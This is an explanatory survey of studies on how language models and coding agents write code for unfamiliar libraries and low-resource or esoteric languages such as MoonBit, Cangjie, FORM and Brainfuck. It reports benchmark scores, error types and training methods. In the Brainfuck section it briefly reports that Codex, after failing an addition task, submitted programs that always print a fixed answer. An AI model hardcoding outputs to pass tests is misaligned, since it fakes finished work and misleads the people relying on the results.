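NumPy's own `where` works with only a condition. In another program, a model called `len(x)` on an ndonnx array and also called `ndx.average`. Both would work in NumPy but not in ndonnx. So even a library that is completely new to a model can trigger the conflict between training and prompt if it resembles one the model knows well.

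Other errors were in the program's logic rather than in how it called a particular function. In a task that involved scaling each row of a table to a given mean, a model used `sum` where it needed the mean, so the result was wrong even though every call was valid.

Real searches fall well short of these ideal conditions. In *To See is Not to Master*, three search methods found only 19% to 23% of the required functions for ndonnx and 4% to 10% for numba-cuda. Irrelevant results can also make a model perform worse. The pass@1 of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on ndonnx fell from 20% without documentation to 15% with the simplest search.

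Each paper proposes a way to give the model practice. *To See is Not to Master* has a model write thousands of exercises for a library, discards those that fail automatic checks, and trains the model on the rest. This raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on ndonnx from 23% to 48%, and supplying the ideal specifications as well raised it to 56%. The researchers tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and a company would have to repeat the training as its library changed.

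*Learning from Execution* describes a system that keeps notes without changing the model. After each task, the system stores working code for each function, advice drawn from failures, and warnings about invented names, then adds the relevant notes to later prompts. This raised pass@1 by an average of 18.4 percentage points over documentation search alone. The notes depend on run-time errors and test results, so the method suits companies that already have good tests.

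### Running code instead of reading about it

A coding agent can also learn by running code during the task. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (Hellin, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with using documentation. Agents answered 514 questions about digital models of buildings, using IfcOpenShell, a Python library that reads such models. In one condition, the agent wrote a single program, saw its output and answered. In the other, it could keep writing and running code.

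Without documentation, GLM 4.7 answered 19.1% of the questions correctly when limited to a single program and 56.0% when it could continue past the first. Adding documentation in the second condition raised the score to 56.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The smaller GLM 4.5 Air gained more from documentation, rising from 25.7% to 30.6%.

Despite this result, capable agents may still need documentation. IfcOpenShell is a mature library, and Hellin and colleagues point out that GLM 4.7 had probably seen plenty of it in training. Much of the difficulty also came from the building files, which use different names for the same property. One file stores a door's width as `Width`, another as `NominalWidth` and a German one as `Breite`. A model can quickly find the name by inspecting the file, but not by reading the library's documentation.

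### Working out what an API does from its outputs

Sometimes a model has neither documentation nor readable code to work from. A remote service, for example, may return results without revealing how it produces them. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (Ashok, Thomason and May, September 2026) tested whether models can work out what such an API does by experimenting with it.

They took 741 Python functions from public benchmarks, renamed each one `test_func`, renamed its arguments `arg0`, `arg1` and so on, and removed its explanatory text. The model could call the function but not see its code. It started with two example calls. In each round it planned an input, tried it, revised its guess about the function and decided whether to stop, with a limit of 25 calls. Finally, it described the function in words.

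The researchers scored these descriptions in two ways. Llama 3 70B compared each one with the true description and rated it from 1 to 5. Qwen3-Coder 30B turned each description into code, and the researchers measured how often that code gave the same output as the hidden function. Code written from the true descriptions matched only 73% of the time, so a perfect score on the second measure is not realistic.

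The best model scored 2 or lower on more than 45% of the functions. The paper calls this model Claude-4-Opus but cites Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.7. For about a quarter of the functions, no model gave a description that showed full understanding. Some of these were solvable, because two people with graduate training in computer science worked out both of the unsolved examples printed in the paper, using only the same kind of calls as the models.

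Most models did about as well with just the two initial examples as they did when they could also call the function. Five models, including Claude-4-Opus and Gemini 3 Flash, did significantly better when they could call it, but the gains were small.

Ashok and colleagues used an AI agent to classify every failure by the three strongest models (Claude-4-Opus, Claude-4-Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash). The largest group, 48.7%, came from insufficient exploration. The models seldom tried inputs that could disprove their current guess. In one case, Claude-4-Opus had seen that the function returned "hello" and "Hello" unchanged, and then tried:

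```
test_func("World")    World
test_func("world")    world
test_func(42)         Error: arg0 must be a string
test_func("HELLO")    HELLO
test_func("test")     test
```

The model concluded that the function returns any string unchanged, but it actually deletes every plus sign. A single input such as `"a+b"` would have revealed the error, whereas testing more ordinary words would not, because they contain no plus signs.

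In another 43.3% of failures, the model stopped with a guess that contradicted a result it had already received. For example, one function checks whether a string contains a lower-case letter followed immediately by a capital. The function returned `False` for `"ABC"`, but Claude-4-Opus still concluded that it returns `True` for any string with a capital letter.

Hallucination accounted for only 0.7% of the failures. Here it means that the model's reasoning referred to example calls that never took place, so the figure can't be compared with the rates at which models invent packages or functions. It indicates that these models kept an accurate record of their experiments. They had trouble choosing informative experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

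When the researchers added standard software-testing advice to the prompts, such as trying empty inputs and boundary values and predicting each output in advance, scores generally fell. The set-up may understate what a current coding agent can do, because the models had to keep their reasoning very brief and could try only one input at a time, whereas an agent with a command line could write a script that tries hundreds. However, the functions were short and stored nothing between calls, and many real services are more complicated.

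Training improved the models more than advice did. Ashok and colleagues trained small models with rewards from a second copy of the same model, which was given the true description of each function. This copy rewarded inputs that would test the current guess and penalised stopping with a wrong guess. After training, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.591 out of 5, close to GPT-5-mini's 2.595. The trained models were no better at guessing from the two initial examples, so the improvement came from how they explored and what they learned from the results.

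## How well do models write languages with little or no training data?

A model writing in an unfamiliar language can get the keywords, punctuation and types wrong, as well as the kinds of things it gets wrong with a new library in a language it knows. One such syntax or type mistake is enough for a compiler to reject the whole program. Many models from 2024 and 2025 failed to produce code that compiled on almost every task. Some newer models do much better, and documentation and further training both help, but a program that compiles may still be wrong.

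### The same tasks in nine languages

Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, gave four models the same problems in nine programming languages. Python and Java have a lot of public code, while R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket have much less. The other two, Gleam and MoonBit, are general-purpose languages whose first stable versions came out in 2024, so the models had almost no Gleam or MoonBit code to learn from.

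The researchers translated three sets of problems into Gleam and MoonBit. HumanEval contains short Python problems that OpenAI wrote to test Codex, MBPP contains similar simple Python tasks, and McEval-Hard contains 227 more difficult tasks. Gleam's creator checked a sample of 50 and found no major issues. The models received each function's description and opening line, and had to write the rest without documentation. Each model attempted each task ten times.

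The table shows pass@1 on McEval-Hard as a percentage, along with the number of public GitHub repositories for each language in July 2025.

| Language | Repositories | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 77.7 | 88.9 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59.3 | 86.4 | 72.6 | 64.7 |
| R | 981,000 | 55.0 | 80.1 | 47.9 | 40.3 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65.4 | 69.1 | 62.1 | 54.5 |
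| Haskell | 155,000 | 53.8 | 84.0 | 31.6 | 27.0 |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52.4 | 73.2 | 48.4 | 44.8 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32.3 | 52.1 | 33.0 | 28.2 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Scores range from 59% to 89% for the high-resource languages, from 27% to 84% for the low-resource ones, and from 0% to 1% for Gleam and MoonBit. o3-mini, which reasons before answering, scored highest in all seven of the better-known languages, but its reasoning helped little in a language whose syntax it hadn't learned.

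On HumanEval and MBPP, the models solved between 5% and 20% of the Gleam and MoonBit tasks. Even that overstates their knowledge, because some of the tasks are trivial. One MoonBit task asks for the volume of a cube:

```
fn volume_cube(l: Int) -> Int {
  return l * l * l;
}
```

The prompt already contains the first line, and the second would be equally correct in Java.

Syntax errors caused most of the failures in Gleam and MoonBit, including about two-thirds of GPT-4o's and up to 90% of o3-mini's. In the other languages, they typically accounted for less than 10% of failures, except in Java, where the figure was about 30%. The models usually wrote valid Racket or Julia but made logic errors, whereas they rarely wrote valid Gleam.

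### Newer models

All four of those models are old, and the training data of both OpenAI models ends in October 2023, before either language had a stable release. Later models are more likely to have been trained on new languages. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them in February 2026 on Cangjie, which Huawei released in June 2024 for writing apps for its HarmonyOS operating system. Without any help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of 155 HumanEval problems, Qwen3-Max solved 8% and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 3%. Whether a language counts as no-resource therefore depends partly on the model.

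The same models did much better when they could search Cangjie's documentation and run code for up to 15 turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to 82%, Qwen3-Max to 74% and DeepSeek-V3.2 to 63%. Removing either the documentation search or the ability to run code lowered Qwen3-Max's score by 20 percentage points.

Coding agents have also written large programs in MoonBit. In *SWE-AGI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 22 complete systems from their official specifications, including file-format readers and parsers for other programming languages. Each system needs 1,000 to 10,000 lines of code. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 of the 22, GPT-5.2-Codex 17, Claude Opus 4.6 15 and Claude Opus 4.5 10. Six other models tried only the six easiest systems, and none completed more than two.

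A system counts as complete only if it passes every hidden test, and some failures were close. Claude Opus 4.6's reader for YAML, a configuration format, passed 344 of 345 tests. But the agents could compile their code, run a tenth of the tests, and resubmit after a failure. These results aren't directly comparable with the 1% that older models scored on single functions, and they don't show how much MoonBit the newer models already knew. The MoonBit project, which has an interest in good results, also hosts the benchmark.

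The strongest models of early 2026 may have few problems left with short tasks in low-resource languages. *aoc 2025 llm benchmark recap*, a personal blog post written with AI assistance, reports on ten models that attempted programming puzzles in 12 languages, including Racket, OCaml and ReScript. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all 120 answers right on the first attempt. The other eight all made mistakes in at least four languages. Each model ran only once, so small differences between them mean little.

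Some agents avoid writing in the unfamiliar language. ReScript compiles to JavaScript and allows raw JavaScript inside its files. In an earlier run of the same puzzles, Kimi K2.5 wrote entire solutions in raw JavaScript. The strongest agents that Sharma and colleagues tested on deliberately strange languages often wrote Python programs to generate code in those languages.

### Examples, documentation and further training

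A company with its own language may not be able to wait for newer models or send its code to an outside provider, so Giagnorio and colleagues compared several ways of teaching an existing model Gleam and MoonBit.

Three of these change only the prompt:

- Few-shot prompting adds worked examples. For each task, the researchers searched a collection of public functions for the five whose descriptions were most similar, and put them in the prompt.
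- Documentation retrieval starts with a second model, GPT-4o mini, which writes a plan for the task and turns each step into a search query, such as "How to sort a list?". It then summarises the passages that the search finds.
- A fixed manual covers every language feature that the benchmark tasks need. The researchers included this to estimate the most that a prompt could achieve, since nobody could write such a manual without knowing the tasks in advance.

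The other methods change the model's weights. Fine-tuning takes an instruction-tuned model, one already trained to follow instructions, and trains it on descriptions paired with functions. Further pre-training starts from the base model, the version before instruction tuning, and continues training it to predict the next token, using whole code files and documentation in the new language.

Further pre-training leaves the model able to write the language but poor at following requests. To fix this, the researchers took advantage of the fact that Qwen's developers publish both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of their model. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives the change that instruction tuning made, and the researchers added that change to the model that had learned the new language:

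new weights = further-trained base + (instruction-tuned model − original base)

All three models must have the same architecture, so that each weight in one corresponds to a weight in the others. The calculation is simple arithmetic and needs no further training or graphics chips.

The table gives pass@1 on McEval-Hard for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, with the gain over the same instruction-tuned model without help in brackets.

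| Method | Gleam (%) | MoonBit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Five examples | 1.3 (+0.9) | 5.8 (+4.9) |
| Retrieved documentation | 0.9 (+0.5) | 7.0 (+6.2) |
| Fixed manual | 1.8 (+1.4) | 6.6 (+5.7) |
| Fine-tuning | 3.0 (+2.6) | 10.9 (+10.1) |
| Further pre-training | 12.5 (+12.1) | 25.9 (+25.0) |
| Further pre-training plus weight difference | 26.1 (+25.7) | 32.6 (+31.7) |

The prompts helped more on easier tasks. With the manual, the model solved 32% of the HumanEval tasks in MoonBit, up from 11%, and 16% in Gleam, up from 6%. Training helped much more than the prompts did, with further pre-training and the weight difference together raising the scores to 51% in MoonBit and 56% in Gleam.

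Giagnorio and colleagues think further pre-training beat fine-tuning because it can use more of the available code. Fine-tuning requires functions with written descriptions, which left only 0.5 million tokens for MoonBit, compared with 13.7 million for further pre-training. This is plausible, but the two methods also started from different versions of the model, so the amount of data may not explain the whole difference.

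After the full treatment, the model scored about as well on MoonBit (32.6%) as it had on Racket without help (33.0%). The MoonBit code used came from only 262 repositories, so a large company might well have enough code in its own language to do the same. A smaller model may also be enough, since Qwen 3 8B, given the same treatment, outscored a fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B by an average of 12 percentage points across the two languages and three benchmarks.

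### What a short syntax guide can do

The fixed manual did little for difficult MoonBit tasks, but a similar document worked far better with larger models in Cangjie. *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CangjieBench, a benchmark of 248 tasks that first appeared in March 2026. The tasks are 164 single functions from HumanEval and 84 complete classes from ClassEval, another Python benchmark. The researchers tested six models, all either closed-weight or larger than 200 billion parameters, because smaller ones had scored near zero in a pilot.

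Researchers compared five methods for generating Cangjie code. The first gives the model only the task. The second adds a syntax guide a few pages long (2,146 tokens) that covers 20 topics, such as loops, strings and classes. The third searches public Cangjie code for three relevant passages, and the fourth searches the official documentation for three. In the fifth, a coding agent can read the documentation, run the compiler and revise its program.

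The table shows pass@1 when the model had to work from a written description.

| Model | Direct (%) | Syntax guide (%) | Code search (%) | Documentation search (%) | Agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.8 | 50.4 | 33.9 | 26.2 | 66.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.3 | 40.7 | 23.0 | 23.8 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.8 | 39.5 | 9.7 | 8.1 | – |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2.8 | 33.9 | 16.5 | 14.1 | 19.0–21.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.0 | 30.2 | 10.9 | 20.2 | – |
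| ERNIE 4.5 | 2.0 | 24.6 | 10.5 | 8.5 | – |

The syntax guide beat both kinds of search for every model. A search helps only if it returns pages about what the model will get wrong, and often it didn't. For a task that required taking pieces of a string, the documentation search returned pages about lists, and the model then called `substring`, which Cangjie doesn't have. The guide covers the basic rules that almost every program needs, so it doesn't depend on a good query.

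Only GPT-5 did better as an agent than with the guide, by 16.5 percentage points. The agents did not receive the guide, so they had to find the same information in the documentation. They also used far more tokens. GPT-5 averaged about 470,000 tokens per task as an agent, compared with about 6,000 with the guide.

Asking a model for several programs can use fewer tokens than running an agent. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-5 write ten programs for each HumanEval task with the guide, and at least one was correct for 96% of the tasks. The agent solved 85% and used about eight times as many tokens. This comparison favours the ten programs, because someone needs good tests to identify the correct one. It also covers only small, self-contained tasks, and in a large project an agent's ability to find and read the right files may matter more than syntax.

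### From syntax errors to API errors

Cheng and colleagues sorted the failures into seven types, using a language model to label them and a second model to check the labels. The five most common types in the tests with written descriptions were:

| First error in the failed program | Direct (%) | Syntax guide (%) | Code search (%) | Documentation search (%) | Agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
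| Syntax from another language | 83.9 | 30.0 | 56.6 | 60.9 | 46.1 |
| Nonexistent or misused API | 12.4 | 34.6 | 32.5 | 26.4 | 30.0 |
| Wrong type, or changing a fixed value | 2.6 | 16.3 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| Name defined twice | 0.0 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Wrong result | 0.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 9.4 |

The other two types, crashes and timeouts, were rare. A typical syntax error is a loop that begins `while i < n`, as in Python or Rust, when Cangjie requires `while (i < n)`. Where the models had not learned Cangjie's rules, they used those of other languages.

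The guide cut these syntax failures from about 1,190 to 280, but API failures rose from about 175 to 330. The labels record only the first error in each program, so correcting the syntax exposed API errors that were already there.

Python habits can be so strong that giving a model a correct Python solution makes its code worse. The researchers repeated every test with the Python version of the program in the prompt, as when a team moves existing code to Cangjie. In the tests with the syntax guide, adding the Python code lowered GPT-5's HumanEval score from 64% to 45%, and nearly all of the drop came from programs that no longer compiled. When GPT-5 worked as an agent, it could correct such errors, and the Python code raised its score from 67% to 77% across all 248 tasks.

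### Valid syntax is not a correct program

Documentation helps models write valid programs much more than it helps them write correct ones, and a compiler can't detect when a valid program fails to do what the user wanted.

Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Documentation Retrieval Improves Planning Language Generation*, studied this with PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. A PDDL program lists the possible actions, the starting situation and the goal, and separate software called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In BlocksWorld, the simplest of the four test domains, a robot hand stacks blocks. Suppose a model describes picking up a block like this:

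```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (clear ?b) (ontable ?b) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?b)
               (not (ontable ?b))
               (not (clear ?b))))
```

This is valid PDDL, but it leaves out `(not (handempty))`, which would record that the hand is now full. The planner could then produce a plan that fails in the real problem because the robot picks up a second block while still holding the first.

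With documentation, Llama 4 Maverick's share of valid programs in BlocksWorld rose from 0% to over 90%, and its share of correct plans rose from 0% to over 80%. Results were worse in harder domains. When the model revised its programs using documentation looked up for each error, 63% were valid in Logistics, a delivery domain, and 55% led to correct plans. In Barman, a drink-mixing domain, 1% were valid and none led to correct plans. Adding documentation to the revision step in Logistics raised the share of valid programs by 3 percentage points but lowered the share of correct plans by 1 point. The models in this study were fairly small or old, so the absolute scores are out of date.

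The gap is wider in FORM, a language that particle physicists have used since the 1980s to manipulate very long algebraic expressions. In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) tested recent open models in September 2026. Without documentation, none of them wrote a valid program for any of 100 instructions.

Models can solve some FORM tasks without documentation, although Chargeishvili concludes that the language is almost absent from their training data. Another of the benchmarks has 32 self-contained tasks, 22 of which have a single correct result. Without documentation, DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved nine of those 22, GLM-5.2 eight and GLM-5.3 seven. These models must know some FORM, or at least enough about similar languages to guess it. The tasks are closer to ordinary symbolic algebra than the set of 100 instructions, which depends more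 on features peculiar to FORM.

In the next table, every model except FORM-8B received the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide. FORM-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B that Chargeishvili trained on FORM. A program counts as correct if its result matches the reference. On the algebra and tutorial tasks, FORM checks this by subtracting one expression from the other, so equivalent expressions count as matches even if they are written differently.

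| Model | 664 fully specified tasks, correct (%) | Tutorial tasks, runs (%) | Tutorial tasks, correct (%) | Self-contained algebra tasks, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORM-8B | 97.7 | 43.2 | 14.6 | 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.5 | 31.8 | 22.0 | 50.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.8 | 54.5 | 19.5 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 62.3 | 25.0 | 14.6 | 54.5 |

GLM-5.3 wrote the most tutorial programs that ran, but two-thirds of them gave the wrong result. The tutorial and algebra sets are too small to rank the models by correct answers. On the 100 instructions, 65% of GLM-5.3's programs ran, but only about 6% of those that could be checked matched the reference. The 6% figure understates the model's accuracy because many instructions are vague. For example, one requires "the coefficient of a specific term" without naming the term.

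One of FORM-8B's own programs illustrates how a valid program can go wrong. The task was to add up powers of a symbol. The program sets `E` to zero, runs this loop and then prints `E`:

```
#do i = 1, 5
  Local E = E + x^`i';
#enddo
```

The program prints only x⁵, not the x + x² + x³ + x⁴ + x⁵ that a programmer used to other languages would expect. In FORM, each `Local` statement replaces the previous definition of `E` unless a `.sort` command comes between the two. No error message appears, so only someone who checks the answer will find the mistake.

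FORM-8B was trained on model-written programs that ran in FORM, gave nontrivial output, and matched their instructions according to another model. Training on these 4,633 examples took about 35 minutes on one GPU. The variety of examples mattered a lot. A version trained only on 2,465 fully specified tasks did almost as well as the full one on similar tasks (96%), but only 29% of its programs for the 100 instructions ran, compared with 83% for the full version.

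FORM-8B's lead on the 664 tasks is large, but the same person built the training data and the benchmarks, so the data and benchmarks may share conventions that the other models had no chance to learn. The experiment also left out closed models such as Claude and GPT.

### Do repository counts predict accuracy?

Repository counts predict broad differences in score between languages well, but they are a poor guide to small ones. In the McEval-Hard results of Giagnorio and colleagues, the rank correlation between repository count and score across all nine languages is between 0.85 and 0.95 for each of the four models. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Among the five low-resource languages alone, the correlation is 0.9 for GPT-4o, 0.5 for o3-mini and 0.3 for both Qwen models. Five languages are too few for a precise estimate, but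 repository counts clearly don't explain all the differences in score.

Models probably write a language better when it resembles a better-known one. Lua has about half as many repositories as R, yet the models scored higher in Lua in 11 of 12 comparisons across the three benchmarks. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest this is because Lua is more like Python. The models also scored higher in MoonBit than in Gleam in 10 of 12 comparisons, even though MoonBit has only a seventh as many repositories. This may be because MoonBit's function definitions look like Rust's. Nobody has tested either explanation by varying similarity while keeping the amount of training data constant.

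Comparing two nearly identical languages is a better way to test whether the amount of training data matters. Oracle SQL and MySQL are both versions of SQL, the standard language for querying databases. According to HackerNoon's *comparing llms coding abilities across programming languages*, the puzzle site LeetCode has 15 times as many published solutions in MySQL as in Oracle SQL. On the same 321 problems, the success rates of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were 10 to 19 percentage points lower in Oracle SQL. More data seems to help, although the models may have memorised some of the MySQL solutions instead of learning the language better.

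Elixir is sometimes offered as a counter-example. It has far less public code than C#, but Dashbit's *Why Elixir is the best language for AI* reports that Claude Opus 4 scored 80.3% in Elixir and 74.9% in C#, its second-best language. The article credits features of Elixir such as immutability (values can't change once created), but its author, José Valim, created Elixir and is not a neutral source. The scores come from *AutoCodeBench (2025)*, a set of model-generated problems in 20 languages, and the Elixir problems may have been easier. In the puzzle experiment of *aoc 2025 llm benchmark recap*, where every language had the same problems, four of the ten models made no mistakes in Elixir, compared with seven in Java and all ten in Python.

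The type of task can matter more than the language. Shen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2, without help, solved 3% of tasks that involved writing Cangjie from a description and none that involved translating Java into Cangjie. But it fixed 56% of 32 Cangjie programs that each contained one bug. A program with a bug is also a long example of valid syntax, and the model often needs to change only a line or two.

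## Can a coding agent learn an unfamiliar language during a session?

A coding agent can experiment with an unfamiliar language before answering, and the strongest agents of early 2026 mastered some very strange languages this way. Two studies of the same 80 programming tasks reported very different results. In March, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reported that no model prompted in the study solved more than about 11% of the tasks in any of five languages. In June, Sharma and colleagues reported that six agents' average scores across four of those languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%.

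The tasks range from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list, with 20 at each of four levels of difficulty. A program must pass all six of a task's tests. The algorithms are not the obstacle, since GPT, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models each solved 79 or 80 of the tasks in Python. The difficulty comes from the languages, which people invented as puzzles or jokes:

- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them.
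- Befunge-98 programs are grids of characters, and execution can travel through the grid in four directions.
- Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Shakespeare programs look like plays, and the dialogue does the arithmetic.
- Unlambda has no variables and builds everything, including numbers, out of functions.

### Prompting for a finished program

In the March study, each model received a task and documentation for the language, and had to reply with only the program. The researchers also tried adding three solved examples and tested three kinds of repair loop, with up to five rounds. The simplest loop showed the model each test's input, the expected output, the actual output and any error message. Another added a second model as a critic, and the third added both a critic and a planner.

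Examples made almost no difference. Five models each attempted 80 tasks in five languages, and 26 of the 2,000 attempts succeeded without examples, compared with 31 of 2,000 with them. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.505). The best result came from GPT-5.2, which solved 11.2% of the Befunge-98 tasks with the simplest repair loop, and adding the critic and planner did not improve on this. No model solved a task above the easy level in any language, even when Sharma and Chopra sampled eight separate programs per task.

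Sharma and Chopra also tested OpenAI's Codex, using a variant of GPT-5.2, and Anthropic's Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.5, on Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Codex solved 11 Brainfuck tasks and 7 Befunge-98 tasks, and Claude Code solved 10 Brainfuck tasks and 7 Befunge-98 tasks. In the simple repair loop, GPT-5.2 had already solved 5 Brainfuck tasks and 9 Befunge-98 tasks, so Codex raised the total only from 14 to 18. The workshop abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* is therefore generous in describing the agents' results as a two- to threefold improvement.

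Codex did well on tasks that handle text one character at a time, usually solving them within three attempts. Eight of its nine failures on the easy Brainfuck tasks involved reading and printing whole numbers. Sharma and Chopra concluded that if a technique like this is missing from the training data, "no amount of iteration or retrieval can synthesize it from first principles".

### Giving agents a workspace

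The June results contradict that conclusion, at least for newer agents. Sharma and colleagues dropped Unlambda because its interpreter was slow, and ran each agent through all 80 tasks of a language in one session. The two set-ups differ in several ways:

| | March, prompted models | June, agents |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The program's text, in a single reply | A file, which the agent can edit or generate |
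| Language rules | Documentation in the prompt | A reference card in the agent's instructions |
| Test runs | None, or up to five repair rounds | Unlimited, with inputs the agent chooses |
| Feedback from the scored tests | Inputs, expected and actual outputs (repair loops only) | How many of the six tests passed |
| Scored attempts | One final program | Up to three submissions |
| Work kept between tasks | None | All files |

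The next table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the March results in the top three rows. GPT-5.4 xhigh is GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting.

| System | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, repair loop | 0 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 variant | – | – | 8.8 | 13.8 | – |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | – | – | 8.8 | 12.5 | – |
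| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |

These scores are stable, as Sharma and colleagues ran every combination three times and the number of solved tasks never varied by more than two. One model's identity is less certain, because the paper's settings list Kimi K2.5 as `kimi-k2-thinking`, the name of an earlier model.

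Scores on ordinary programming would not have predicted this ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problem reports from Python projects, the same six models got between 73.0% and 79.6%, and Kimi K2.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 mini.

### Why the results differ

Newer models probably explain a large part of the gap. In the closest comparison, with both models running in Claude Code, the number of solved Brainfuck tasks rose from 10 with Claude Opus 4.5 in March to 64 with Claude Opus 4.6 in June. However, the attempt limits and instructions also changed, so the newer model may not account for the whole increase.

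It is hard to tell which models the March study tested. When Sharma and Chopra revised the paper in May, they changed the model names from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 xhigh, Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Kimi K2 to Kimi K2.5. Yet every score in the two main tables stayed the same, which would be very unlikely if they had run new models, so the March names are more likely to be right. If the May names were right, the same GPT-5.4 xhigh would have gone from 6% to 99% in Brainfuck just because the set-up changed.

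Tools and a workspace alone are not enough for a model to learn an unfamiliar language. As agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 each solved four Brainfuck tasks, one fewer than GPT-5.2 had solved in March without a workspace.

In Whitespace, though, the set-up clearly matters a lot. Every prompted model scored zero, which Sharma and Chopra attributed to a lack of training data. They also found that models included visible text, such as an English introduction, even when told to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks. An agent avoids this problem by writing a Python script that puts the invisible characters in a file. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an 84-line script of this kind before attempting its first task. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which was weak in the other three languages, solved 65 of the 80 Whitespace tasks. The zeros in March probably reflect the required answer format more than an inability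 to learn the language's rules.

Leaked answers probably don't explain the high scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 came out before Sharma and Chopra published the benchmark on 10 March, so the models probably weren't trained on the published tasks. The agents also got less information from the scored tests than the models in the March repair loops did.

### Writing Python that writes Brainfuck

The strongest agents wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck, a technique known as metaprogramming, and rarely wrote long Brainfuck programs directly. Task E04, which requires a program to read two integers and print their sum, shows why.

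A Brainfuck program receives 57 as two characters, "5" and "7", and each memory cell holds only a number from 0 to 255. To add two numbers, the program has to turn characters into digits, handle minus signs, carry from one digit to the next, and turn the result back into characters. The benchmark's tests include 999 + 1 and −50 + −25. Codex's first attempt in March assumed single digits, so for 5 + 7 it printed one wrong symbol instead of "12". In later attempts it resorted to programs that always print "12" or "0".

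Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its programs for the first three tasks by hand, and none was longer than 115 bytes. Its first submission for E04, a handwritten program of 1,884 bytes, failed. Opus then wrote a Python library, `bflib.py`, and used it to generate a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program that passed all six tests.

A much simplified version of such a library looks like this:

```
class BF:
    def __init__(self):
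        self.code = []
        self.position = 0

    def goto(self, cell):
        step = cell - self.position
        self.code.append(">" * step if step > 0 else "<" * -step)
        self.position = cell

    def move(self, source, target):
        self.goto(source)
        self.code.append("[-")
        self.goto(target)
        self.code.append("+")
        self.goto(source)
        self.code.append("]")
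```

At the start of a program, calling `move(0, 3)` produces `[->>>+<<<]`. This loop subtracts one from cell 0, moves three cells right, adds one, and moves back, repeating until cell 0 reaches zero. The Python code tracks the current position, so the model doesn't have to count arrows. If `move` has a mistake, the model fixes it once and regenerates the program.

Opus used simple functions like these to build more complicated ones that copy and compare cells, reserve memory, and store a number as a row of decimal digits with a separate cell for its sign. GPT-5.4 xhigh arrived at a similar design for E04. Neither agent's instructions mentioned generating code.

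Sharma and colleagues give two accounts of how Opus solved E04. In one, a transcript they describe as coming from a run with looser rules, Opus switches to Python before submitting anything. Its first generator stores each number in a single cell and passes two of the six tests. Opus then rewrites it to handle larger and negative numbers. The final program is 24,500 bytes long, the same length as in the other account, so both may describe the same run. If they do, the failed program in the other account was not handwritten. In both accounts, Opus succeeded by improving the Python program rather than patching the Brainfuck.

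The library became more useful as the session went on. In the transcript, Opus had already written code for multiplication and the greatest common divisor when it reached a task about the least common multiple of two numbers. It planned to combine the two, since the least common multiple is *a* × *b* divided by the greatest common divisor, and to divide before multiplying to keep the intermediate numbers small. When the memory layout still became unmanageable, it replaced the division with repeated subtraction. A model that starts afresh on every task, as in March, can't build up tools this way.

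### What happens without the generator

To test how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues required the two strongest agents to write Brainfuck directly. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved tasks to 27, and GPT-5.4 xhigh fell from 79 to 29. Both agents also did much worse in Befunge-98.

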